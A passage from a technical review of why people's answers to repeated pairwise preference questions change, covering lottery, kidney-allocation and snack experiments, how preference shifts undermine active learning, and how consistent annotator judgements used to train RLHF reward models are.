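The studies lasted only days. Participants who completed all five sessions of the larger study took about 201 hours, or a little over eight days, from start to finish. That is long enough to reveal inconsistency but too short to show much about how someone's moral views might change over a career or after a serious illness.

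The rates also depend on which questions the researchers chose to repeat. An active learner that looks for near-ties will ask more questions like the controversial kidney pairs and the hard lotteries than a survey that picks pairs at random. An error rate measured on random pairs will therefore tend to be lower than the rate for the questions such a learner asks.

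## Why do the answers change?

A respondent who gives the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Thursday may have clicked carelessly on one of those days, may see the two patients as almost equally deserving, or may have changed their mind about what matters. Averaging repeated answers can cancel out random errors, but if the respondent changed their mind between answers, the average may describe a preference they never had.

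### Slips of attention

People sometimes misread a question or press the wrong button. Researchers can measure how often this happens by asking questions that have an objectively better answer. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had 718 people make eight choices each between two lotteries, one of them plainly better. People picked the worse lottery 5% of the time. The rate was 7.6% when the lotteries differed only by five percentage points in the chance of the larger prize, and 1.3% when one lottery's largest prize was no bigger than the other's smallest, so people make fewer slips when the difference is easy to see.

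People make slips on easy questions as well as hard ones. In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants rarely changed their answers on the uncontroversial pairs. If slips were equally common on the controversial pairs, they would explain less than a tenth of the changes there.

### Near-ties

In random utility models, such as Bradley-Terry, random disturbances mostly change the answer when the two options are close. Psychologists have a more detailed account of where these disturbances come from, the drift diffusion model. In this model, a person weighing A against B keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at zero and changes at each moment:

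X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(A) − u(B)) + ε(t)

The middle term pulls the total towards the better option, and ε is random noise with a variance of one. (The "drift" in the name is this pull, not a lasting change in preferences.) The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. If each step is small, the probability of choosing A is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−2αb(u(A) − u(B))))

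This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the utility difference multiplied by 2αb. If 2αb equals one, the imaginary respondent chooses A 67% of the time, as before. A respondent with the same values who waits for twice as much evidence chooses A 80% of the time. Hurried people can therefore look less consistent than patient people even when their values are the same.

The model also predicts that close decisions take longer. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017), students took a median of ten seconds to choose the first time they saw a hard pair of lotteries and four seconds for an easy pair.

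Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the link between closeness and inconsistency in their Zurich experiment. They estimated each student's utility function from 20 lottery pairs asked about only once, then used it to calculate how close the options were in the 37 pairs they repeated. Using separate questions kept inconsistent answers from affecting the estimate of closeness. Across the repeated pairs, the correlation between the average utility gap and average consistency was 0.71.

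Near-ties can't be the whole explanation, because fresh disturbances alone wouldn't produce the fall in agreement over time that Spicer and colleagues found.

### Weights that vary

The weights themselves can also vary randomly from one question to the next around a fixed average, which is called preference noise. For instance, a respondent might care more about dependents just after talking to an elderly parent. In their simulations of active learning, Keswani and colleagues distinguish preference noise from response noise, which depends only on how close the two utilities are.

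Two pairs of patients show the difference. In the first, A has one more dependent and B has waited one year longer, so A leads by 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.1. In the second, A has three more dependents and B has waited four years longer, so A leads by 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.1. With Bradley-Terry errors, the respondent would choose B about 48% of the time in both pairs. If they instead made no errors, but their weight on dependents varied normally around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, they would choose B only 2% of the time in the first pair but 25% in the second, because three dependents triple the effect of the variation. They would never choose a patient who was worse on every feature, as long as all the weights stayed positive.

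A mood usually lasts longer than one question, so answers given close together should agree more often than answers given far apart. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern within a single session. The researchers reanalysed data from 30 people who each made 210 choices between snacks, with 60 of the pairs appearing twice. The more choices came between the two appearances, the less likely people were to choose the same snack again. The researchers attribute this to a changing "mindset". For example, seeing French fries may remind someone that they want something salty, which then affects their next few choices.

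### Changing answers on purpose

Some people vary their answers on purpose, which economists call deliberate randomisation. Suppose a respondent is torn between two moral views. Patient C is worth 10 on the first view and 2 on the second, while patient D is worth 2 on the first and 10 on the second. If the respondent judges each option by the view least favorable to it, choosing either patient is worth 2, but a coin toss between them is worth 6, because it averages 6 on both views. When the question is repeated, the respondent can approximate the coin toss by sometimes choosing C and sometimes D.

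The main evidence comes from Agranov and Ortoleva's study of 80 students. Most of the students varied their answers even when they knew a question would appear three times in a row, and Agranov and Ortoleva asked them why. Two independent readers classified the explanations and agreed on those of 52 students who had varied their answers. Of these 52, 41 said they had done it on purpose, six said they had changed their mind, and none called it a mistake. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

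Response times support these explanations. In this part of the experiment, students took a median of seven seconds to choose from a hard pair the first time, but only two seconds each the second and third times. That was no longer than they took to repeat an obvious choice, so they probably weren't weighing the options again. In another part of the experiment, 29% of the students paid about five cents at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them.

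The behavior also occurs in choices that don't involve gambles. In a separate test, 57 students chose between $13 for each of three people and an unequal split that gave $17 to themselves, $27 to a second person and $1 to a third. When they knew they would answer three times in a row, 42% varied their answers. This choice is more like a kidney decision than a lottery is, because it involves fairness to other people.

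Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise but doubt that this explains most changed answers. They point out that the brain may produce new noise each time a question is asked, even if the person recognises it. Announcing the repeats may also suggest to participants that the researchers expect different answers.

Their Zurich experiment tested the explanation more directly. After answering each question four times, the students could choose a mixture of the two lotteries, with a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of getting the first one. If they had been randomising on purpose, their four earlier answers should have been split in the same proportions as the mixture they chose. Students chose a 25%, 50% or 75% mixture in 945 cases, and their earlier answers matched it in only 15% of them.

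Even someone who made each of the four choices at random, using their preferred odds, would match exactly only about 40% of the time. But 15% is far below that, and in 61% of these cases the student had given the same answer all four times. Conversely, in about half of the cases where a student's answers had varied, the student chose not to mix the lotteries at all.

In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney also concludes from a new experiment that random variation in choice explains most mixing, and a true preference for mixtures only a small share. By contrast, Agranov and Ortoleva found in *Ranges of Randomization* that most people chose to randomise in most questions when they had the option, even as the value of one alternative varied widely. Deliberate randomisation therefore seems real when people know about the repeats or can ask for a coin toss. It is a weaker explanation for the kidney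 studies, where the repeats were unannounced and often days apart.

### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Respondents may not have a settled preference when the questions start. Few people have had to weigh an elderly dependent against years on a waiting list. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely argued in 1999 that such preferences become more stable with experience.

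Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, review several accounts of how this happens. In one, people search their memory for relevant attitudes and events, and their emotions influence what they remember first. In another, people who are about to choose an option come to value its features more and the other option's features less. Someone leaning towards the patient with three dependents might start to feel that dependents matter more than they had thought, which would affect their later answers too.

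In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed instead that people already have underlying tastes but need experience to discover them. On this view, early answers are poor guesses at those tastes.

Both accounts predict unstable answers at first and more stable ones later, but they differ on where the answers should settle. If people discover existing preferences, two similar groups who see the questions in different orders should end up with much the same preferences. If people construct preferences as they answer, the first few questions can permanently affect the preferences they end up with.

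The available experiments don't settle this. Agranov and Ortoleva argue against discovery because most of their students still varied their answers late in the session, but students who were hedging on purpose would have varied them however well they knew their own tastes. In the British gambling experiments, practice made people more consistent but didn't move them towards higher average payoffs. They may have built a preference during the task, or discovered a taste for something other than the average payoff.

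### Order and wording

If people construct their answers on the spot, how a question is asked can change the answer. Pommeranz and colleagues describe research showing that people may choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a loss instead of a gain. For example, a survey could say that a patient gains ten years of life with a transplant, or that the patient loses ten years without one. People also give the most important feature more weight when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option to match the other in value.

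An option's position on the screen can also affect people's choices. In the experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Granic, people were 3.6 percentage points more likely to choose a lottery when it appeared on the right.

These effects act like persistent errors, so repeating the exact question won't reveal them. Only changing the wording or layout can show that the answer depended on it. Unlike random errors, these effects also tend to push many people's answers in the same direction.

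### Does answering change the preference?

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate the items again. The chosen item's rating went up and the rejected item's went down. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good or accepted something flawed. People reduce the discomfort by thinking better of what they chose. Another explanation is that people infer their tastes from their own behavior. A shopper who remembers buying a shampoo may assume they liked it, even if they bought it only because it was on sale.

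Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings could spread apart after a choice even if the person's preferences had not changed. Suppose someone rates two mugs at 5 out of 10, but their real liking is 5.5 for the first and 4.5 for the second, and each rating contains a random error. They will usually choose the first mug because they already like it more, a difference hidden by the errors in the first ratings. When they rate the mugs again, the ratings will be 5.5 and 4.5 on average, so a one-point gap appears.

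In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, although part of the result survives. The practical objection still required better experiments. One solution is to have a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing. Any spread in that group can't come from the choice, so researchers can subtract it. Another is to let people believe they have chosen when the outcome is random, so the "choice" reveals nothing about their tastes.

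*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that unpublished negative results explained it. The effect may also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated holiday destinations more highly three years after the destinations were chosen, but only if they had made the choice themselves.

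Most of this evidence comes from ratings, and studies of later choices have found less support for an effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic first paired a lottery at random with one that was plainly worse or plainly better, so that people would either choose it or reject it. They then paired it with a different lottery. People who had chosen these lotteries the first time picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them. The experiment shows that choosing something isn't enough to change later choices between gambles. It doesn't show what happens after a difficult choice, because the first choices were obvious and would have caused little dissonance. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports no evidence of an effect in an experiment that specifically asked people to compare the items.

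Zylberberg and colleagues did find signs of change in choices between snacks. They could predict people's choices better by assuming that each choice raised the value of the chosen snack and lowered that of the rejected one, by an average of 18 cents on the $0 to $3 scale people had first used to value the snacks. Better prediction alone doesn't prove that the values changed, since a choice can also correct an inaccurate first rating, as Chen and Risen pointed out. The falling agreement between repeated choices is better evidence, because fixed values wouldn't produce it.

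This kind of change makes people more likely to repeat a choice, because the chosen option gains value. It can also reverse their preferences between other pairs. Suppose someone values crisps at $1.50 and chocolate at $1.60. If choosing crisps over nuts raises the value of crisps by 18 cents, they will now prefer crisps to chocolate.

### Changing one's mind

People can also change their preferences for good reasons. The imaginary respondent might learn how much patients suffer while they wait and raise the weight on a year of waiting from 0.20 to 0.35. One dependent is then worth about 0.86 years of waiting instead of 1.5. If A has one more dependent and B has waited one year longer, the answer changes from A to B. If B has waited two years longer, the respondent chooses B before and after the change in weight.

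When a person's preferences change, their answers to related questions shift in the same direction and stay changed in later sessions, whereas random errors go in both directions. A change in preferences also tends to reverse the closest comparisons first, so finding most reversals among near-ties doesn't prove that they were random errors.

More than one weight may change. Keswani and colleagues simulate respondents who simplify their rule to save effort, respondents who start to consider more features, and respondents who replace their original preferences entirely. In each case, the early and late answers conflict, but the respondent might have reasoned carefully throughout.

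### When people look more consistent than they are

Memory has the opposite effect when people copy an earlier answer instead of thinking again. Suppose they do this on a share m of repeated questions, and two fresh answers would differ with probability d. The observed rate of disagreement is then

(1 − m) × d

If d is 20% and people copy 40% of their answers, only 12% will differ. High agreement a few minutes later may therefore reflect memory more than preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva note that earlier researchers recommended spacing repeats far apart and not telling people about them, to make the answers more independent.

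### Comparing the patterns

The table shows the pattern to expect if each cause acted alone. Many entries are inferences from how the cause works rather than results of direct tests.

| Cause | Does an immediate repeat disagree? | Does disagreement grow with the interval? | Does it cluster on near-ties? | Would averaging help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Occasionally | No | Only slightly | Yes |
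| Random disturbances | Yes, if the noise is new each time | No | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Preference noise | Rarely, if the mood lasts | Yes, then it levels off | Yes, especially with large trade-offs | Yes, across different occasions |
| Deliberate randomisation | Yes | No | Mostly | No, a majority vote hides the wish to mix |
| Construction or discovery | Sometimes | Yes, mainly early on | Probably | Not if it includes the unsettled early answers |
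| Order and wording | Not if the presentation is identical | Only if the presentation changes | Probably | Only across different presentations |
| Change caused by choosing | No, agreement rises | Yes, as other choices intervene | Yes | No |
| A change of mind | Rarely | Yes | Often | No, it mixes old and new preferences |
| Memory or a wish to seem consistent | No, it hides disagreement | Yes, as memory fades | It hides disagreement there | No, copied answers add nothing |

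### What two answers can't show

If a respondent chooses A and then B, either answer could be a slip, or both could be honest. Asking many questions twice gives an overall rate of disagreement, but several causes could produce the same rate.

Suppose a survey repeats its questions within a session and again two weeks later, and answers differ 12% of the time within the session and 20% of the time across the two weeks. To estimate how many preferences changed, assume that no preference changes within a session, so errors cause all of the 12%. Assume also that errors are independent and equally likely on every question and in either direction.

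If a preference reverses between the two sessions, the answers will differ unless exactly one of them is an error. They therefore differ 88% of the time. If r is the share of preferences that reversed,

0.12 × (1 − r) + 0.88 × r = 0.20

r = 0.08 / 0.76 = 10.5%

The result is larger than the eight-point rise in disagreement because errors hide some of the reversals.

But the same percentages could arise without any change in preferences. If people copied 40% of their answers from memory within the session and none two weeks later, the answers they didn't copy would differ 20% of the time on both occasions. A mood that lasted through the session but passed within two weeks could also produce the increase.

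The share of preferences that reversed could also be higher than 10.5%. Suppose that all the errors and reversals occur on near-ties, which make up 40% of the questions, and that answers to repeated near-ties differ 30% of the time within a session. To produce the same results, half of the preferences on near-ties, or 20% of all preferences, would have to reverse. Each reversal might reflect only a tiny change in the weights.

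A third session, another two weeks later, would help narrow this down. If people changed their minds once, between the first two sessions, their answers in the second and third sessions should differ only 12% of the time. If people's moods vary from session to session, answers in any two sessions should differ 20% of the time. If preferences keep reversing at random at the same rate, answers in the first and third sessions should differ about 26% of the time. Fading memory would also give 20% for any two sessions. To distinguish it from mood, the researchers would have to disguise the repeated questions within a session so that people didn't recognise them.

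## What happens to active learning when preferences shift partway?

If a respondent's preferences change partway through, an active learner keeps choosing questions based on the old preferences. It can end up with the wrong model and no sign of the error.

### A change that stays hidden

In the earlier search for t, the number of years of waiting that one elderly dependent is worth, there were eight equally likely values from 0.5 to 7.5. Suppose the respondent starts with t at 1.5 and makes no errors. They choose B at k = 4 and again at k = 2, which leaves only 0.5 and 1.5. Then they spend a weekend looking after an elderly parent, and t rises to 6.5.

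The system now asks about k = 1, the only question that separates the two remaining values. The respondent chooses A, as they would have before the weekend, so the system settles on 1.5 and stops. It will now give the kidney to B whenever B has waited between two and six years longer than A, even though the respondent would give it to A.

Repeating the question with k = 4 would have exposed the change, because the respondent would now choose A. The new answer contradicts the old ones at any k from 2 to 6, so a system that picked its third question at random would have had a five in seven chance of finding the contradiction. The active learner could not have found it, for the same reason that it never detects a mistaken answer.

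The system can follow a change only within the range it hasn't ruled out. If t had risen after the first answer instead, the respondent would have chosen A at k = 2 and k = 3, and the system would have settled on 3.5, the highest value left. The range narrows with each answer, so a later change is more likely to fall outside it.

### A system that allows for errors

A system that assumes a 10% error rate never rules anything out completely, so it can recover from a shift, but slowly. The table shows such a system, which asks the question with the highest information gain each time. The respondent's preference changes from 1.5 to 6.5 after the second answer, and the respondent happens to make no errors.

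| Question | Extra years B has waited (k) | Answer | Probability that t = 1.5 | Probability that t = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | B | 23% | 3% |
| 2 | 2 | B | 44% | 1% |
| 3 | 1 | A | 72% | 1% |
| 4 | 2 (repeat) | A | 28% | 3% |
| 5 | 3 | A | 7% | 7% |
| 6 | 4 (repeat) | A | 2% | 19% |
| 7 | 5 | A | Under 1% | 31% |
| 8 | 6 | A | Under 1% | 47% |
| 9 | 7 | B | Under 1% | 80% |

When two values predict different choices, each answer multiplies the odds by nine in favor of the value that predicted it. The two old answers both favored 1.5 over 6.5, which put the odds at 81 to 1. The answer at k = 1 didn't change the odds, since both values predict A there. The new answers at k = 2 and k = 3 each canceled one old answer, which made the odds even. In general, if n old answers and m new ones separate the two values, the odds in favor of the old value are 9^(n − m) to 1. Someone who had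 given ten such answers before changing their mind would have to give ten new ones to bring the odds back to even.

This system needed several extra questions because it kept the old answers. It took seven questions to give 6.5 a probability of 80%. If it had discarded the old answers and started again after the change, it would have reached 88% after four.

Two of those seven questions were repeats. If the system had deleted each question after asking it, it could still have asked about k = 3, 5, 6 and 7 after the third answer. After asking those, it would have had no questions left and a probability of 68% for 6.5.

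### Simulated respondents who change their minds

Keswani and colleagues tested how much this matters when several weights are unknown. They simulated respondents with linear utility functions and drew the weights at random from between −1 and 1. Each option had between 3 and 15 features, and each feature had a value from 1 to 10. The system asked for up to 50 comparisons, then predicted the respondent's choices on 1,000 new ones. The results for each setting are averages over 50 simulated respondents.

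The simulations compared random questions with two active learners: a version-space learner using Tong and Koller's distance rule, and a Bayesian learner using BALD. At every step, each active learner drew 1,000 new pairs and asked about the one with the best score. With five features there are ten billion possible pairs, so a learner would almost never have drawn a pair it had already asked about. The simulations therefore don't show whether repeating questions would have helped.

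When preferences were stable, answers had no errors and the model had the right form, both active learners beat random questions in every case. The researchers then had each respondent change their weights once, after about 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. The table describes the four main kinds of change. The last two columns give rough estimates of how many of the respondent's new choices the old weights would still predict. These estimates are based on how the simulation draws its weights and are not results from the paper.

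| Kind of change | What the respondent does | Old weights still right, 5 features | Old weights still right, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downscale-ordered | Keeps only the most important feature | 73% | 67% |
| Downscale-random | Keeps only one feature, picked at random | 63% | 59% |
| Upscale-ordered | Goes from one feature to all of them | 73% | 67% |
| Random-switch | Adopts completely new weights | 50% | 50% |

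With five features and an early change, the Bayesian learner recovered well. When respondents dropped all but their most important feature after about ten comparisons, it overtook random questioning within another ten, on average, while the version-space learner took longer. Even when respondents switched to completely new weights, the Bayesian learner was ahead of random questioning within 20 comparisons.

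With ten features, the advantage largely disappeared. When respondents simplified their preferences after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active learners did about as well as random questions or worse through the end of the test. The same was true after a complete switch. Accuracy also fell further at the moment of change when the feature that remained was chosen at random, as the table would suggest.

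Smaller changes in preferences hurt active learning much less. Keswani and colleagues also simulated respondents who switched from using all the features to using only their top four, or the reverse. Both active learners recovered well and continued to outperform random questions, though by a smaller margin when respondents switched between all the features and their top two.

The active learners would presumably have caught up somewhere beyond 50 comparisons, as the researchers expect. But people use active learning because they can't ask that many questions, so a method that saves questions only in a long survey loses most of its appeal.

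### Why the questions stop helping

All three methods fitted the same kind of model to all the answers, so answers from before the shift distorted the random method's model too. If a respondent's preferences change after 30 of the 50 comparisons, about 30 answers reflect preferences they no longer have. The active learners lost their lead because they also used the distorted model to choose questions.

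For example, suppose the version-space learner, which selects near-ties where it can, has learned that one dependent is worth 1.5 years of waiting. It will tend to select pairs that trade one dependent for one or two years, or two dependents for three. If the respondent's value has since risen to 6.5 years, they will choose the patient with more dependents every time. Those answers show that the value has risen but not how far, so the learner has to raise its estimate step by step before it reaches the pairs the respondent now finds difficult. Random questions cover the whole range throughout, so some of them are useful for learning the new weights.

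A complete reversal would be even harder to notice. If every weight changes sign, nearly tied pairs stay nearly tied, so the respondent's answers to them would reveal little about the change. A question about two very different patients would reveal it immediately, but the system would not select that question because it already predicts the answer with high confidence.

Researchers described this problem in 2011 for data streams, where a program classifies items that arrive over time. *MOA Concept Drift Active Learning Strategies for Streaming Data* (2011) warns that conventional active learners concentrate on uncertain items near the decision boundary and miss changes elsewhere. *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues, 2011) reports that strategies designed for changing data react well to changes wherever they occur.

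The number of features probably matters because the system has more to relearn when a respondent has ten weights. After a change at comparison 30, only about 20 questions remain, which is two per weight with ten weights and four with five. Keswani and colleagues don't explain why the Bayesian learner recovered faster than the other learner. It may be because the Bayesian learner re-estimates the level of noise as it goes. Conflicting answers look like noise, so they make the system less certain of its earlier conclusions and more likely to ask about them again.

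### Noise without a lasting change

Keswani and colleagues also tested respondents whose preferences stayed the same on average but whose answers varied. To model response noise, they added a random error with standard deviation σ to the difference between the two options' utilities. The Bayesian learner did better than random questions even when σ was high, and at σ = 2 it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The version-space learner had an advantage only when σ was low.

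For preference noise, the respondent drew new weights for each question from a normal distribution around their average weights, with a variance of σ²/d for each of the d weights. At almost every noise level, neither active learner did noticeably better than random questions. Above σ = 1, all three methods had trouble learning the average weights.

The same σ means more noise in the preference-noise test than in the response-noise test, which may partly explain why preference noise looks much more harmful in these results. With features that run from 1 to 10, preference noise disturbs the utility difference of a typical random pair by about 4σ, compared with σ for response noise. With five features, preference noise at σ = 1 would reverse about one answer in five on random pairs, while response noise at σ = 2 would reverse about one in eight.

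Preference noise could still be harder to deal with for another reason. A system can reduce the effect of response noise by asking about patients who differ more, because the utility difference grows while the error stays the same size, but with preference noise the error grows too.

In a further test, the noise faded with each comparison, with a standard deviation of σ/√t at comparison number t. This is a simple model of people settling on their preferences as they answer. The active learners did much better than random questions when the fading noise was in the responses, but when it was in the preferences, they again had an advantage only if the noise was small.

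### The wrong kind of model

Keswani and colleagues also fitted linear models to three kinds of respondent whom such models can't represent.

Some respondents used short decision trees. When there were few features, both active learners did about the same as random questions or worse. When there were many, the Bayesian learner was marginally better after 30 comparisons. Other respondents let the importance of one feature depend on another. Active learning still helped after 30 comparisons if there were far fewer of these interactions than features, but accuracy fell as the number of interactions rose. A third group relied on features that the system couldn't see. As more features were hidden, every method became less accurate and the choice of questions mattered less.

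These errors mostly made active learning useless rather than harmful. A system with the wrong model is poor at predicting which questions will be informative, but a poorly chosen question is often no worse than a random one. Late changes in preference did more damage because the system's early guesses had been right, and it had collected many answers supporting them.

### Is active learning to blame, or the fixed model?

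The learners in these simulations gave every answer equal weight and could not represent a change of mind. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a system could ignore the first few answers or give less weight to old ones, so that recent answers determine the next question. Their results are therefore evidence only against active learners that assume fixed preferences. But they also point out that these adjustments usually require knowing in advance what kind of instability to expect.

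In the eight-value example, a repeat is worth about three times as much when the system allows for a change in preferences. After two answers, the system with a 10% error rate scores a repeat of k = 4 at 0.05 bits. If it also assumes a 10% chance that the respondent has just adopted a new value of t, with all eight equally likely, the same repeat is worth 0.15 bits. The question with k = 1 is still worth more, at about 0.52 bits.

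Several later projects have tested learners designed for changing preferences. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models the respondent as having several "moods", each with its own utility function, and moving between them according to rules that depend on what has just happened. The system chooses questions to learn both the moods and the rules. It learned the changes efficiently in driving simulations, but the simulated people changed in the way the model assumed.

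Other methods detect changes and respond to them. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes a system that requests more labels as soon as it detects a change, then fewer than usual for a while before returning to its normal rate. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (2024) simulated a decision-maker whose preferences changed at the third of several rounds of questions. A method that adjusted to the change produced better final solutions than one that didn't, but it had a clear advantage in the early rounds only when the change was severe.

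Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, studied a system that picks which of several language model responses to show a user and then learns from the user's rating. Like many such systems, theirs measures its uncertainty about a response from how many similar ones it has tried:

σ = √(gᵀA⁻¹g), where A = λI + Σ g_t g_tᵀ

Here g lists the features of the response, the g_t are the features of the responses shown so far, λ sets the initial uncertainty and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't include the ratings, so each new response can only lower the uncertainty, even if the user's rating shows that the prediction was badly wrong. After a change in taste, the uncertainty stays low for the features the system had learned best.

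PEARL adds uncertainty back when a prediction error is larger than that user's recent average, but only for the kind of response that caused the error. If someone who liked short answers starts to prefer long ones, the system can relearn their preferred length without losing what it learned about how much they value accuracy. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models, and simulated changes in the users' preferences. With moderate changes, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always showed the response with the best predicted rating, and 2.5 points higher than the best existing method of its type. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as the simpler system. A model that never updated scored 0.480, while showing responses at random scored 0.537.

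PEARL's advantage of 3 to 10 points over methods that discount or discard all old data equally is more relevant to Keswani and colleagues' suggestion. It suggests that the remedy should depend on what has changed. However, PEARL's trigger fires in about 40% of interactions, so ordinary variation in the ratings must often set it off.

Adding some randomness is a simpler precaution. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarizes product reviews for a particular reader and learns which aspects of the product they care about. In a simulation where the reader's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, a version that chose review passages partly at random recovered better than one that used a fixed rule, and was less likely to keep showing passages about the old interest.

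Randomness also helps a system detect a change. PEARL relies on wrong predictions to do this, but a preference learner that asks only about near-ties makes hardly any firm predictions. It gives A and B about equal chances, so neither answer is much evidence of a change. In the eight-value example, the system gives A a 55% chance at k = 1 but only a 12% chance if it repeats k = 4. An answer of A to the repeated question is therefore much stronger evidence of a change, although a single such answer could still be a slip.

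### From simulations to people

None of these tests followed real people whose preferences changed while an active learner was questioning them. Keswani and colleagues called for a study in which people answer both actively chosen and random comparisons, and noted that it would be slow and expensive. The five-session kidney study didn't provide this evidence, because nearly all its comparisons were random.

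That study shows which simulated changes are realistic. The participants with stable answers resemble the simulated respondents who simplified their preferences, although Keswani and colleagues found only a gradual, modest change. This change may reflect tiredness rather than a change in values, but either would cause the same problem for a system that fits a model to the answers. If most changes are this mild, the simulations suggest that active learning could keep much of its advantage.

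The participants with unstable answers and unstable models are a harder case, because their weights change in a way that is closer to preference noise or a series of switches than to a single change. They also judged patients on eight features and had answered 60 comparisons before the second session, twice as many as the simulated respondents gave before the latest change. An active learner that kept all of those answers at full weight would have even more old answers to outweigh.

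## How consistent is the human feedback used to train language models, and what does inconsistency do?

Developers use pairwise comparisons to train language models to give responses that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt and two responses, then choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score responses. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

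The reward model is a utility function in which a neural network usually replaces the weighted sum. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair, the training program tries to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, y_w is the response the annotator chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function. This quantity falls as the chosen response's score rises above the other's. As *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains, some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same choices, so inconsistent answers can affect both methods.

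### One answer per pair

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) points out that the standard process treats annotators as interchangeable, which makes one answer per pair seem sufficient. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes that answer as a random draw from the population. If 70% of people prefer response A, a randomly chosen annotator has a 30% chance of choosing B, even if everyone has firm views. A reward model can average out this variation over many pairs, and it usually learns more from new pairs than from second answers to old ones. Wu used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs.

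A dataset with one answer per pair can't show whether the annotator would give the same answer again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Disagreement between annotators doesn't show whether they would repeat their answers either, since each of them might be perfectly consistent.

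### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small direct test of consistency. Participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. For each question, one response drew on personal details they had supplied and the other didn't. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

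| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 77%. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between "slightly" and "much" fits the pattern in the kidney and lottery studies, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

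Here 32% of answers didn't match, compared with 10% to 24% in the gambling studies. The measures differ, though, because a participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent here without having reversed their choice. Someone who picked from the five options at random would have stayed on the same side only 40% of the time. If every change had been a reversal caused by an independent error, the error rate would be 20% by the 2p(1 − p) formula.

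Because the "slightly better" answers had low consistency, the researchers left them out of the data for their reward model. The model predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices, which they describe as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%. That comparison makes the model look closer to perfect than it is. If two answers from the same person match 73.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a perfect model of people's real preferences would predict about 85% of their answers.

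People seem to be more consistent when they judge how similar two responses are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses from 1 to 5. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the responses in the opposite order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point.

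These ratings differ from the ChatGPT comparisons in too many ways to show that preferences are less stable than other judgements. The repeats came in the same round of work, probably within half an hour, so annotators may have remembered some of their answers. A one-point change counts as small on this scale, but in the ChatGPT comparisons a one-point change from "slightly better" counted as inconsistent. There were also only 24 repeats, too few to rule out larger changes in up to about 12% of cases.

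### Do annotators have preferences to report?

RLHF relies on the assumptions that annotators have preferences about the responses and that the task captures them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check both assumptions before deciding how to combine different people's answers. They draw on survey research that began with Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were barely related. He concluded that these people had no opinion on the issue and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

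Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types, from no preference to a real one. The table shows how they classified 44 cases in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same model. These come from PRISM, the dataset of rated responses that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also used.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example, with scores out of 100 | Cases |
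|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or a failure to read the response | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
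| Genuine preference | A real view, though not yet a settled one | Agreement with a criticism of people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 |

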